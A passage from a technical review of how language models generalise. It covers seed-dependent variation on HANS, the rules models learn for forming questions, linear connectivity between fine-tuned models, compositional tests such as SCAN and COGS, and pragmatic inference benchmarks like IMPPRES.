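McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would vary even more if pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with five separately pretrained copies of BERT-Large, a bigger version of the model, each fine-tuned 20 times on MultiNLI. Accuracy on the standard test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. The rank correlation between MultiNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so choosing the run with the best MultiNLI score would do little or nothing to improve HANS accuracy.

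Most of the other challenge sets gave similar results, although the correlation reached about 0.4 for items with spelling errors. Scores on different challenge sets were also only weakly correlated with each other unless the sets tested the same weakness, and no single group of runs did well on all of them.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds. On MultiNLI, pairs of fine-tuned models agreed on 93.6% of items when they shared a pretraining seed and 90.1% when they did not. On the non-entailment items of HANS, agreement was 88.3% with a shared seed and 81.9% without one. Accuracy on those HANS items varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pretraining seeds.

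Much of the 81.9% agreement could arise by chance, because most BERT models answer "entailment" to most of these items. The average accuracy in McCoy and colleagues' runs was about 15%, and two models that each answered "non-entailment" on a random 15% of the items would agree on about 75% of them.

### Two rules for English questions

It is hard to tell exactly which rule a BERT run follows, because each run has its own mixture of biases. A test based on English yes-no questions is simpler because the training data fit two known rules equally well, as in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments.

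English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A *linear rule*, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and a *hierarchical rule*, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause, both produce this question, so a learner who sees only examples like this could adopt either rule.

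They come apart on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

- The first auxiliary from the left is "doesn't". Moving it gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", which is not English.
- The main clause is "My unicorn does move", since "who doesn't sing" only describes the unicorn. Moving its auxiliary, "does", gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models from scratch on this task with a vocabulary of 72 words. The training and ID test questions all fit both rules, while the OOD questions fit only the hierarchical one. A model that follows either rule therefore scores 100% on the ID test, but on the OOD test it scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear one.

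The training data also contained statements that the model only had to copy, and these determined which rule it learned. Some were *centre-embedded*, meaning that a clause interrupts the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does above. Others were *right-branching*, with any extra clause at the end. Qin and colleagues trained 50 models on each version of the data, and every model scored 100% on the ID test. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

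Their explanation is that centre embedding separates a subject from its verb by a varying number of words. Nearby words are therefore a poor guide for predicting the verb, so a model has to keep track of which subject the verb belongs to. Once a model represents sentences this way, it can easily adopt the hierarchical rule.

A second task counts against a simpler explanation, that the copied statements made the form of the OOD questions familiar because both were centre-embedded. In this task, the models had to put sentences like "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with the subject ("smiles"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("smile"). Qin and colleagues classify this example as right-branching.

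When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models did worse than chance on right-branching out-of-distribution sentences, although they had seen that form most often. As the share of centre-embedded sentences rose to 50%, most models began to succeed on both forms. The total amount of data stayed the same, so the models improved on right-branching sentences while seeing fewer of them.

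Mixed data made the result depend on the seed. In one mixture for the question task, a tenth of the examples were right-branching statements. Some runs ended at 100% OOD accuracy and others at 0%, and in others the accuracy kept swinging during training while ID accuracy stayed steady. Qin and colleagues measured the swings by the average change in OOD accuracy between successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model),

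$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t-\text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|.$$

A run that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints has a value of about 0.007, while one that alternates between 20% and 80% has a value of 0.6. In the question task, every run with stable OOD accuracy ended at 0% or 100%. In an unstable run, the rule a researcher finds can depend on when training stopped.

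Qin and colleagues report that variety in the data also mattered, since models trained on few distinct sentence structures tended to memorise them and adopt neither rule. The models were tiny and trained on an artificial language, so the proportions are weak evidence of what large models need. But the experiments show that data for one task can determine which rule a model learns for another, without affecting its in-distribution score.

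### Straight paths between models

Models that follow different rules can also be far apart in a geometric sense. A trained model is a long list of parameters, so two models of the same architecture can be mixed by averaging each parameter:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along a straight line from model B to model A. If its loss rises well above that of the two models on the way, there is a *barrier* between them. Its height is the largest value of

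$$L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big).$$

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied this to McCoy and colleagues' BERT models. They took the five best and the five worst on HANS's non-entailment items for lexical overlap. Models within each group were well connected, but paths between the groups tended to cross a barrier of higher loss on ordinary MultiNLI items. The difference between the groups could therefore be detected with data from the training distribution, even though accuracy on that data didn't show it.

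Juneja and colleagues then clustered the models using only these barriers. A model's cluster was a much better predictor of its lexical overlap score than sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises around the model's minimum. They got a similar result for models that detect duplicate questions, using a challenge set of questions with reordered words.

The larger of the two MultiNLI clusters did better on lexical overlap items but tended to do worse on constituent items. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in this cluster use sentence structure, though in a faulty way, while the others treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. They rejected word order alone as an explanation for the split because the clusters hardly predicted scores on subsequence items. This evidence is weak because a model that ignores word order would also answer "entailment" on those items, so both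 clusters should fail on them under either explanation.

Two models can follow the same rule even if a barrier separates them. Consider a tiny network that computes w₁w₂x and is supposed to output x. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but their midpoint, (0, 0), always outputs 0. The link between barriers and rules is an empirical finding about models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT. It is also a matter of degree, since models near the border of a cluster behave a little like those on the other side. The clusters also differed somewhat in ID performance, so ordinary test scores, though close, gave some information about which cluster a model was in.

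Longer training does not seem to remove the split. As fine-tuning continued, some of the duplicate-question models near the border between the two clusters moved to the larger, better-generalising one, but those near the centre of the other cluster became more firmly part of it.

### The pretraining lottery

These BERT models all had the same pretrained starting point. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied how much the starting point matters by pretraining 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds.

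The pretraining text consisted of geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified each city by a code and never gave its coordinates. Fine-tuning then taught the models a new task, to give the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The OOD test combined cities from both groups and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

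The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but each model's best OOD accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 models, 216 reached no more than 20.5%, which Yang and Park count as no generalisation between the groups. The median accuracy on the ID test was 89%, and models that failed OOD often did as well on it as models that succeeded. Pretraining loss was little help in finding the best models, since the 27 models with the lowest loss included only 2 of the best 15.

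Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each to separate the effects of the two training stages. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in OOD accuracy. This figure is inflated because they had chosen the seven models to range from bad to excellent, which increases the variance between pretraining seeds. The figure fell to 73.6% when they repeated the experiment with 43 randomly sampled models and 10 fine-tuning runs each.

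Even the lower figure may not carry over to language. The same kind of estimate is possible for D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models. They report F, which compares the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation within them. With n fine-tuning runs per pretraining seed, the share of variance due to the pretraining seed is roughly

$$\frac{F-1}{F-1+n}.$$

Yang and Park's grid of seven models has F = 125 and n = 14, which gives the 89.9%. For BERT on HANS, F = 4.95 and n = 20, which gives about 16%. One of the sets with spelling errors gives about 55%. These estimates are rough because there are only five pretraining seeds, but they suggest that the fine-tuning seed mattered more for HANS.

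Yang and Park trace the differences between their models to the internal representation of the cities. When they supplied each city's true coordinates to a model's internal activations throughout training, OOD accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. Supplying the coordinates of the wrong cities left it at 17%. They also trained two poor models to imitate the activations of one of the best. After fine-tuning, these models reached 28% and 27%, compared with 7% for models trained to imitate only its outputs. So a model can learn to give nearly the same answers as a better one without gaining its ability to generalise.

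The imitation recovered only part of what the true coordinates made possible, and Yang and Park did not find which property of a representation makes it good. They reproduced the effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model with ten public pretraining runs. The task was to combine two facts the model had learned separately about invented people and places. Imitating a better run's activations raised the worst run's accuracy from 22% to 40%, while a control that used the model's own earlier activations reached 26%.

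### How many runs a claim needs

Sellam and colleagues distinguish claims about an *artifact*, one particular trained model, from claims about the *procedure* that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data and the training method. A failure in one checkpoint is direct evidence about that checkpoint but only weak evidence about the procedure. If one run fails, we can say with 95% confidence only that the procedure fails in at least 5% of runs. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, all 50 runs without centre-embedded statements failed, which raises that bound to 94%.

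Comparing procedures requires several runs of each. McCoy and colleagues' scores on non-entailed lexical overlap items had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If two equally good procedures both varied this much, single runs of each would differ by more than 17 points about a third of the time. With ten runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages would fall to about 5 points.

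D'Amour and colleagues used StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes in language models, to compare five BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seeds. The models' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the range across the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data.

The stage of training that researchers repeat also matters. McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs all used one pretrained BERT, so the failure on passives could be peculiar to that checkpoint. For claims about pretraining, Sellam and colleagues propose the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which repeatedly takes random samples of pretraining seeds and test items, both with replacement, and recalculates the average score. The spread of these averages reflects both sources of chance. When they used it to compare one million pretraining steps with two million,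 the gain of 0.7 points on MultiNLI was clearly larger than chance, but the gain of 1.1 points on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, was not.

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers mostly test the few checkpoints that developers release. Someone deciding whether to use one of these models cares about that model's own failures. But researchers can't tell from GPT-4's 73.5% on the subsequence items of HANS whether the same training with another seed would have produced a model that scored 60% or 90%.

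## New combinations of familiar parts

A test item made up of familiar words can still be new to a model if those words have not occurred together in that way before. A model shows *compositional generalisation* when it correctly handles new combinations of parts that it saw separately in training. A person who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". A model that can apply "twice" only to verbs it has already seen next to "twice" has learned something other than the usual rule.

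### The argument from systematicity

Experiments on new combinations continue a dispute about whether neural networks can explain human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, based their argument on *systematicity*, the fact that the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand others built the same way. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, restate the argument roughly as follows:

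1. Human thought is systematic. Nobody understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but is unable to understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".
2. A classical symbol system explains why. It represents the first sentence as a structure such as I(a, b, c), with one symbol for "introduced" and one for each person. A system that can build this structure can also build I(b, c, a) from the same symbols.
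3. A neural network may be systematic, but it need not be. It could represent the first sentence without having separate representations of Ann, Bill, Claire and introducing.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks don't explain systematicity, and at best show how a brain might implement a symbol system.

The conclusion is about explanation, so a high test score can't refute it. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who had memorised all four would behave systematically, but the list wouldn't explain why no speaker knows only three. A low score is more informative, since it shows that a network doesn't even behave systematically.

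The second premise has a weakness too. A symbol system could be designed so that "Ann" may only be the person who does the introducing, and that system would not be systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a restriction makes the system more complicated and needs a special reason. But a defender of networks could also appeal to simplicity, because a general rule may be easier for a network to learn than a long list of cases if the training data are varied enough. Experiments can test whether this happens.

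### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a small artificial task called SCAN to test whether networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts. A network receives a command in simplified English and must output a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. The grammar produces 20,910 commands from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct output.

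In the best-known test, the training data include "jump" (JUMP), "run" (RUN) and "run twice" (RUN RUN), but "jump" never appears in a longer command. The test commands include "jump twice", whose correct output is JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and reported these results for the best version on each test.

| Training data | Held-out data | Accuracy (%) |
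|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8 |
| Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" only on its own, other commands in full | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3 |
| "Jump" only on its own, other commands in full | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2 |

A difference in training between "turn left" and "jump" helps explain the failure. The action LTURN also occurred in the output of many other training commands, such as "walk left", so the network was trained on examples that combined it with other actions. JUMP occurred only as the output of the single word "jump".

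The networks' internal representations fit this account. The representation of "run" was close to that of "look", with a cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 means two representations point in the same direction). The training command closest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The networks may therefore have learned what "twice" does to verbs without learning that "jump" is one of them.

*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) addressed this possibility with tests in which every word had already appeared in longer commands, and only a combination such as "jump around right" was new. According to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks showed considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation in these tests, but still did not learn compositionally.

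Lake and Baroni also added a few longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the rest was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner with a general rule for "twice" and "and" should need only enough examples to recognise "jump" as a verb. The gradual improvement looks more like generalisation by similarity to known cases.

Even the successful "turn left" network made errors that are hard to reconcile with a general rule. It handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left". In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command.

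However, SCAN scores depend on the details of the task. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed SCAN, so that networks had to produce the command from the actions. Models that did well on the original did not necessarily do well on the reversed version. A high SCAN score is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to combine parts.

### COGS and the problem of pretraining

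COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is closer to ordinary language. The model must translate an English sentence into a logical formula that records who did what. Some nouns appear in the training data only as subjects, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and are then tested as objects, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Models trained from scratch scored 96% to 99% on ordinary held-out sentences but only 16% to 35% on the new combinations. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) describes this as a common pattern, in which performance falls substantially when known words appear in new contexts or in sentences longer than those in training.

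Pretrained models do much better on COGS, but Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) argue that the test no longer measures the same thing, because a model pretrained on a large corpus has probably seen "hedgehog" as an object many times, whatever its fine-tuning data contain. In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, they replaced the critical words with new strings of letters, or with new tokens that had no pretrained representation. T5, a pretrained model, scored lower in both cases, and lowest with the new tokens.

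Some of that drop may occur because a token with an untrained representation is unlike anything the model processed in pretraining. The model might handle such a token badly even if it had a general rule for nouns. The experiment shows that earlier scores for pretrained models depended partly on familiar words, but it doesn't test how well those models would use a known word in a role where they had never seen it. Testing that would require control over the pretraining corpus.

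### Meta-learning for compositionality

Lake and Baroni later claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer on a very large number of small invented languages. Each training item is a single string containing some examples and a question. For instance, the examples might pair "dax" with a red disc, "fep" with a blue disc, "kiki" with a green disc, "dax blicket" with three red discs, and "fep blicket" with three blue ones. The model must infer that "kiki blicket" means three green discs.

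Because the meanings of the words change from item to item, the model can't memorise them. The training rewards it for inferring a rule from the examples and applying that rule to a word that has appeared only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and it learns a new language only from the examples in its input, as a chatbot learns from examples in a prompt. Lake and Baroni also tested GPT-4 for comparison, and it got 58% of the items right.

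Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the model that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the original test grammar and examples but generated 100 new question strings, and tried each with every possible pairing of words and colours. The model was right with every pairing for 51 strings, with only some pairings for 24, and with none for 25.

The model had mixed results on a string of the form "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Surround" puts its first colour on both sides of its second, and "after" swaps the parts on either side of it, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The model gave this answer for 46% of the pairings, although it succeeded on the very similar "blue surround blue after blue thrice". Shuffling the order of the examples raised the figure to 64%. If a second possible reading also counts as correct, the figures rise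 to 70% and 86%.

Accuracy also depended on the colours, which should make no difference. With the examples in their original order, the model got this string right 62% of the time when the word that had appeared only on its own meant green, and 16% of the time when it meant yellow.

The model failed most clearly on rules whose outputs were shorter or longer than any in training. In the original training data, every rule produced between 2 and 8 discs. The model could learn a new word that meant "repeat 3 times" but not one that meant "repeat 9 times" or "repeat once". When the examples included a word for 9 repeats or 1, it even failed to copy an answer already in its input. Between 2 and 8 discs, accuracy fell for longer outputs, which were also rarer in training.

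Goodale and Mascarenhas then retrained the model on slightly different data. When they removed the rules with outputs of length 4, the new model could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had trained on shorter and longer outputs. When they made all lengths from 2 to 8 equally common, the model had trouble generalising at all.

They did not test people on the new items. Some people would probably also get "red surround blue after blue thrice" wrong, because it is long and has two plausible readings. But it is hard to imagine someone learning to repeat a colour three times and five times but not four. The model's failure to repeat a colour four times is therefore strong evidence that its rule for repetition was tied to the lengths in its training data.

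Their other objection is that Lake and Baroni measured behaviour without explaining why the trained model should be systematic. This objection follows from the original argument, but no test score could satisfy it. The new errors do more damage to the 2023 claim, because they show that the model isn't fully systematic even in its behaviour.

### Step-by-step reasoning on new tasks

The same question arises for *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Zhao and colleagues trained models on letter strings. The models almost never completed a new sequence of two familiar operations, and their errors are better evidence of what they had learned than the low score is.

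The two operations are *rotate*, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and *shift*, which moves the first letter to the end. Models trained on the other three sequences and then asked to rotate twice got the first step right every time, but almost always got the final answer wrong. In one example, a model trained only on "rotate, then shift" had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then shifted the letters to get HFCU instead of rotating them back to HUSP. A model would give the same answer if it repeated its training sequence regardless of the instruction.

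But the training data did not rule out this behaviour. Two operations allow only four sequences of two steps. Without "rotate, rotate", the only sequence left that starts with "rotate" is "rotate, shift". A model could therefore ignore the second instruction whenever the first was "rotate" and still score 100% in training. The experiment shows that the models used this shortcut, but it is much weaker evidence about models that have seen each operation followed by many others.

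Correct answers could also come from the wrong steps. Models trained only on "rotate, then shift" and tested on "shift, then rotate" got every answer right and every intermediate step wrong, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. In a similar test with shifting and reversing a string, where the order does matter, models got every step and every answer wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the length and format of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings never got a string of two, three, five or six letters completely right. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model produced a four-letter answer. Models generalised better to new lengths when the researchers packed the training text into segments that exposed them to a range of lengths.

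The format tests inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Accuracy fell as more tokens changed, especially when the changes affected the letters or the operations. This is weaker evidence of a failure to generalise, because editing a letter or an operation can change the problem. If a meaningless token replaces one of the letters, it isn't clear what the correct answer should be.

The paper supports its account with a bound on a model's expected loss on test data:

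$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here B is the largest possible loss, Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If none of the test problems can occur in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is greater than B. Since the loss can never exceed B, the bound then holds for any model, including one that has learned the intended rule and makes no mistakes. The case against chain-of-thought reasoning therefore depends entirely on the experiments.

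Goedecke objects in a blog post that the models are too small and that the task is computation rather than reasoning. He argues that real reasoning involves choosing between options and abandoning a bad approach, which these letter problems never require. Zhao and colleagues' results partly address the objection about size, since models with up to 3 billion parameters failed in the same way as tiny ones. They also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models on the letter task. On new sequences of known operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored close to 0% on problems with one or three steps.

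Even these results are a poor guide to how large models reason in ordinary use. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps with 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in one rigid format. Awadalla and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more examples can reduce robustness. A fairer test of the pretrained models would explain the two operations in words and ask for a new sequence without fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial task may not capture the variety of natural language.

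### Variety in the training data

In the letter experiments, a shortcut was available because the training data contained so few combinations. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the training data to find out when a model learns a general rule instead.

The task uses two patterns, ABA and ABB. Given "cat sun cat dog pen", a model should answer "dog", because the first three words follow ABA and the last two must be completed the same way. Given "cat sun sun dog pen", it should answer "pen". The experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of these words. The general rule is to check whether the third token matches the first or the second.

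In some training sets, each token could play only one role. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are always A, and "sun" and "pen" are always B. A model can then identify the pattern without comparing tokens, because "cat" in the third position always means ABA and "sun" always means ABB. Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time. In "sun cat sun pen dog", the pattern is ABA and the answer is "pen", but a model that had learned to associate "sun" with ABB would answer "dog".

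With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained on fully fixed roles did almost perfectly on ordinary test items but failed when the roles were reversed. With a much larger vocabulary they succeeded on both, even though every token still had a fixed role in training. The shortcut of relying on those fixed roles was just as accurate in the larger training set, but it required the model to learn each token's role separately, whereas the general rule is the same for any vocabulary. The model also had fewer examples of each token to learn from. In a set of 5 million prompts with four different tokens each, a given token appears about 200,000 times if the vocabulary has 100 tokens and about 2,000 times if it has 10,000.

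Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside the models. They changed the activations at the third token from those typical of ABA to those typical of ABB, or the reverse, and counted how often the model's answer changed to match. When tokens could play either role, this happened 5% of the time with 100 tokens and almost always with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the 5% figure to 95%. The models with 100 tokens and two patterns still answered new items correctly, so they may have used a different method that also worked on ordinary items, or they may have represented the pattern in a way that this intervention doesn't change.

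Longer training had a similar effect to more varied data. With only 50 or 100 tokens, the intervention began to work long after the models had reached high accuracy. Model size also mattered. With 50 tokens, a 2-layer model responded to the intervention 96% of the time when it first solved the task, while a 12-layer model did not respond at all until much later in training. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Results from small models can therefore lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate large ones.

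A network without attention, which transformers use to compare tokens, also learned the rule when the vocabulary was large. This gives some support to the idea that a network without a built-in symbol system can learn a general rule more easily than a list of cases. But the rule only requires comparing tokens in a five-token input, and the trained models developed only part of the mechanism that earlier research had found in large language models.

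The experiments in this section fit fairly well with the idea that models handle a change better when their training data varied in the same respect. Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks improved as they saw "jump" in more commands, and Li and Webb's models stopped relying on particular tokens when there were many different tokens. The meta-learning model saw a huge number of languages but few output lengths, and its worst failures involved length. The results of the question-formation experiments likewise depended on whether the training sentences had the structure that separates the two rules.

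Two of Goodale and Mascarenhas's results don't fit this account. Their model generalised worse when trained on a more even mix of lengths, and how well the original model generalised depended on which colour was held out, even though the pairings of words and colours varied throughout training. Varied training data makes a model more likely to learn a general rule but doesn't guarantee it. A large language model's training data contains an enormous number of nouns as subjects and objects, so it would be unsurprising if the model handled a new noun in either position. But the data may contain some rarer construction with only a few words, and the model's success with nouns would be little evidence that it can use that construction with other words.

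## Meaning that is not stated

People often mean more than they say. If someone asks "Is there any coffee left?" and hears "The shop is still open", the implied answer is no, although the reply doesn't mention coffee. A model can know all the words in such an exchange, and how they combine, and still miss the implied answer. It can also get that answer by luck, if some word in the reply happens to be associated with it.

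### Four kinds of inference

The sentence "Jo's cat ate some of the fish" supports four kinds of inference:

- **Entailment:** Jo's cat ate something. This must be true if the sentence is true.
- **Presupposition:** Jo has a cat. The speaker takes this for granted.
- **Conversational implicature:** The cat didn't eat all of the fish. A cooperative speaker who knew that it had eaten everything would have said "all".
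- **Unstated context:** The cat could get at the fish. No particular word conveys this, and readers infer it from what they know about cats and eating.

Linguists have tests that separate the first three. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction: "Jo's cat ate some of the fish. In fact, it ate all of it." Continuing with "In fact, it ate nothing" would contradict the first sentence, so the speaker cannot cancel the entailment.

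A presupposition survives negation. "Jo's cat didn't eat any of the fish" no longer entails that the cat ate something, but it still presupposes that Jo has a cat. The same is true of the question "Did Jo's cat eat any of the fish?" Linguists say that the presupposition *projects* out of the negation or the question.

These properties let researchers vary cue words and meaning independently. "Did Jo's cat yawn?" shares almost all its words with "Jo's cat yawned" but doesn't entail it. The question shares fewer words with "Jo has a cat", which does follow. A model that relies on word overlap will tend to accept the first inference and reject the second. Similarly, "Jo's cat didn't yawn" contains a negation but doesn't contradict "Jo has a cat".

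### IMPPRES

In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) used such contrasts to build IMPPRES, a set of more than 25,000 NLI pairs generated from templates. They tested three models trained on MultiNLI: BERT, an older network called InferSent, and a bag-of-words model that ignores word order.

MultiNLI contains few examples from which a model could learn these inferences. When three experts examined 200 of its pairs, at least two of them agreed on only 8 presuppositions and 3 implicatures. Only one of these was of a type that IMPPRES tests.

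For implicatures, each pair has two defensible answers, depending on whether the reader takes the premise literally or includes what it suggests.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Literal answer | Answer with the implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | Neutral | Entailment |
| not all | some | Neutral | Entailment |
| some | all | Neutral | Contradiction |
| all | some | Entailment | Contradiction |
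| not all | none | Neutral | Contradiction |
| none | not all | Entailment | Contradiction |

BERT gave the implicature answer 55% of the time, the literal answer 36% and neither 9%. Jeretič and colleagues take this as strong evidence that BERT learned the implicature from "some" to "not all".

A cruder rule, answering "contradiction" whenever the two sentences have different quantifiers, would produce part of this result. It would match the last column in four of the six rows and pass every control item, since the controls, such as "all" against "none", are all contradictions. But it would give neither answer in the first two rows, which make up a third of the items, and BERT gave neither answer only 9% of the time overall. So the rule can't fully describe BERT, though it may account for some of its answers.

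The other word pairs were less informative because BERT treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, as well as "good" and "excellent". A model that doesn't treat "excellent" as stronger than "good" can't infer why a speaker chose the weaker word, so its errors on these items don't test implicature.

When testing presuppositions, Jeretič and colleagues guarded against one way a model could be right by accident. A model that ignored question marks would correctly infer "Jo has a cat" from "Did Jo's cat go?", but it would also wrongly infer "Jo's cat went". So they counted an item only if the model avoided the second inference and also recognised the presupposition in the plain statement.

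On the remaining items, BERT recognised at least 80% of the presuppositions inside questions, negations and similar constructions. The bag-of-words model recognised at least 90%, but it did no better than chance on the controls, so fewer of its items can have passed the filter. Its success shows that the test requires little, because in these templates a phrase like "Jo's cat" carries its presupposition wherever it occurs, and a model only has to detect the phrase. No model reliably beat chance when the hypothesis concerned someone else, as in "Amy has a cat".

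### Tracing correct answers to surface cues

In *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, Kabbara and Cheung (2022) edited the IMPPRES items to find out what their fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models relied on. In one test, they replaced the names in the premise. "Rose's bird did alarm Peter" entails "Rose has a bird", but after the replacement, the premise is about someone else's bird, so the correct answer is "neutral". BERT's accuracy on possessives fell from 70.6% to 26.3%, and RoBERTa's from 64.8% to 22.6%.

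Much of this drop occurs because the swap made every item neutral, and BERT already did poorly on neutral items. On the original possessive items, it got about 99% of the entailments and contradictions right, but only 31.5% of the neutral items. Its score of 26.3% after the swap is close to that earlier score on neutral items.

BERT's wrong answers on the original items give a better idea of that weakness. The published counts imply that BERT answered "contradiction" to about 345 neutral items and "entailment" to about 200. A model that looked for "has a bird" and ignored the owner would have answered "entailment", so ignoring names can't explain most of these errors.

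In another test, Kabbara and Cheung removed the possession, turning "Alice's painting is amazing" into "Alice is amazing". BERT kept only 4 of the 707 "entailment" answers it had given to the original items, but it kept 529 of its 941 "contradiction" answers. Most of the true contradictions in this part of IMPPRES have a negated hypothesis, such as "Alice doesn't have a painting". BERT was probably relying on the old association between negation and contradiction, although Kabbara and Cheung don't break the errors down by hypothesis.

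They also read 100 random items for each type of presupposition, looking for cues. BERT correctly labelled every hypothesis with "no one" as a contradiction, but got only 53% of the other items of that type right. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because "no one" really does create a contradiction in these items. The errors on verbs like "hide" are stronger evidence, because they are exactly what reliance on word overlap would produce. When the same verb appeared in both sentences, as in "Rene might have hidden" and "Rene hid", BERT answered "entailment" 85% of the time, and that answer was always wrong.

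### Indirect answers

Large language models can take such tests from a prompt, without training on NLI. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, used 600 short exchanges in which a reply implies yes or no. For example, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he replies "I have to work". The researchers completed each exchange once with "which means no" and once with "which means yes". A model with parameters θ is right if it gives the correct version the higher probability,

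$$p_\theta(x_{\text{correct}}) > p_\theta(x_{\text{incorrect}}).$$

For GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available, they checked which word it wrote. Guessing scores 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

| Model | Training after pretraining | No examples (%) | Five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | None | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere 52B | None | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| BlenderBot 2.7B | Conversations | 53.4 | 53.3 |
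| Flan-T5 11B | Tasks, with one instruction per dataset | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Cohere Command 52B | Tasks, with a separate instruction for each example | 60.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4 | Tasks, with a separate instruction for each example | 81.8 | 82.0 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best when each training example has its own instruction. Training on conversations did not help BlenderBot, even though conversations might seem the most relevant training data.

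But most of these models differ in several ways, and OpenAI had not published its exact method. The two Cohere models allow the cleanest comparison, since one, Command, is a fine-tuned version of the other. Command was 10 points better with five examples but less than 2 points better with none.

A single example raised Command's score to 72.8%. Examples with randomly chosen answers worked just as well, so the model can't have learned how to interpret replies from them. It probably just learned to answer yes or no.

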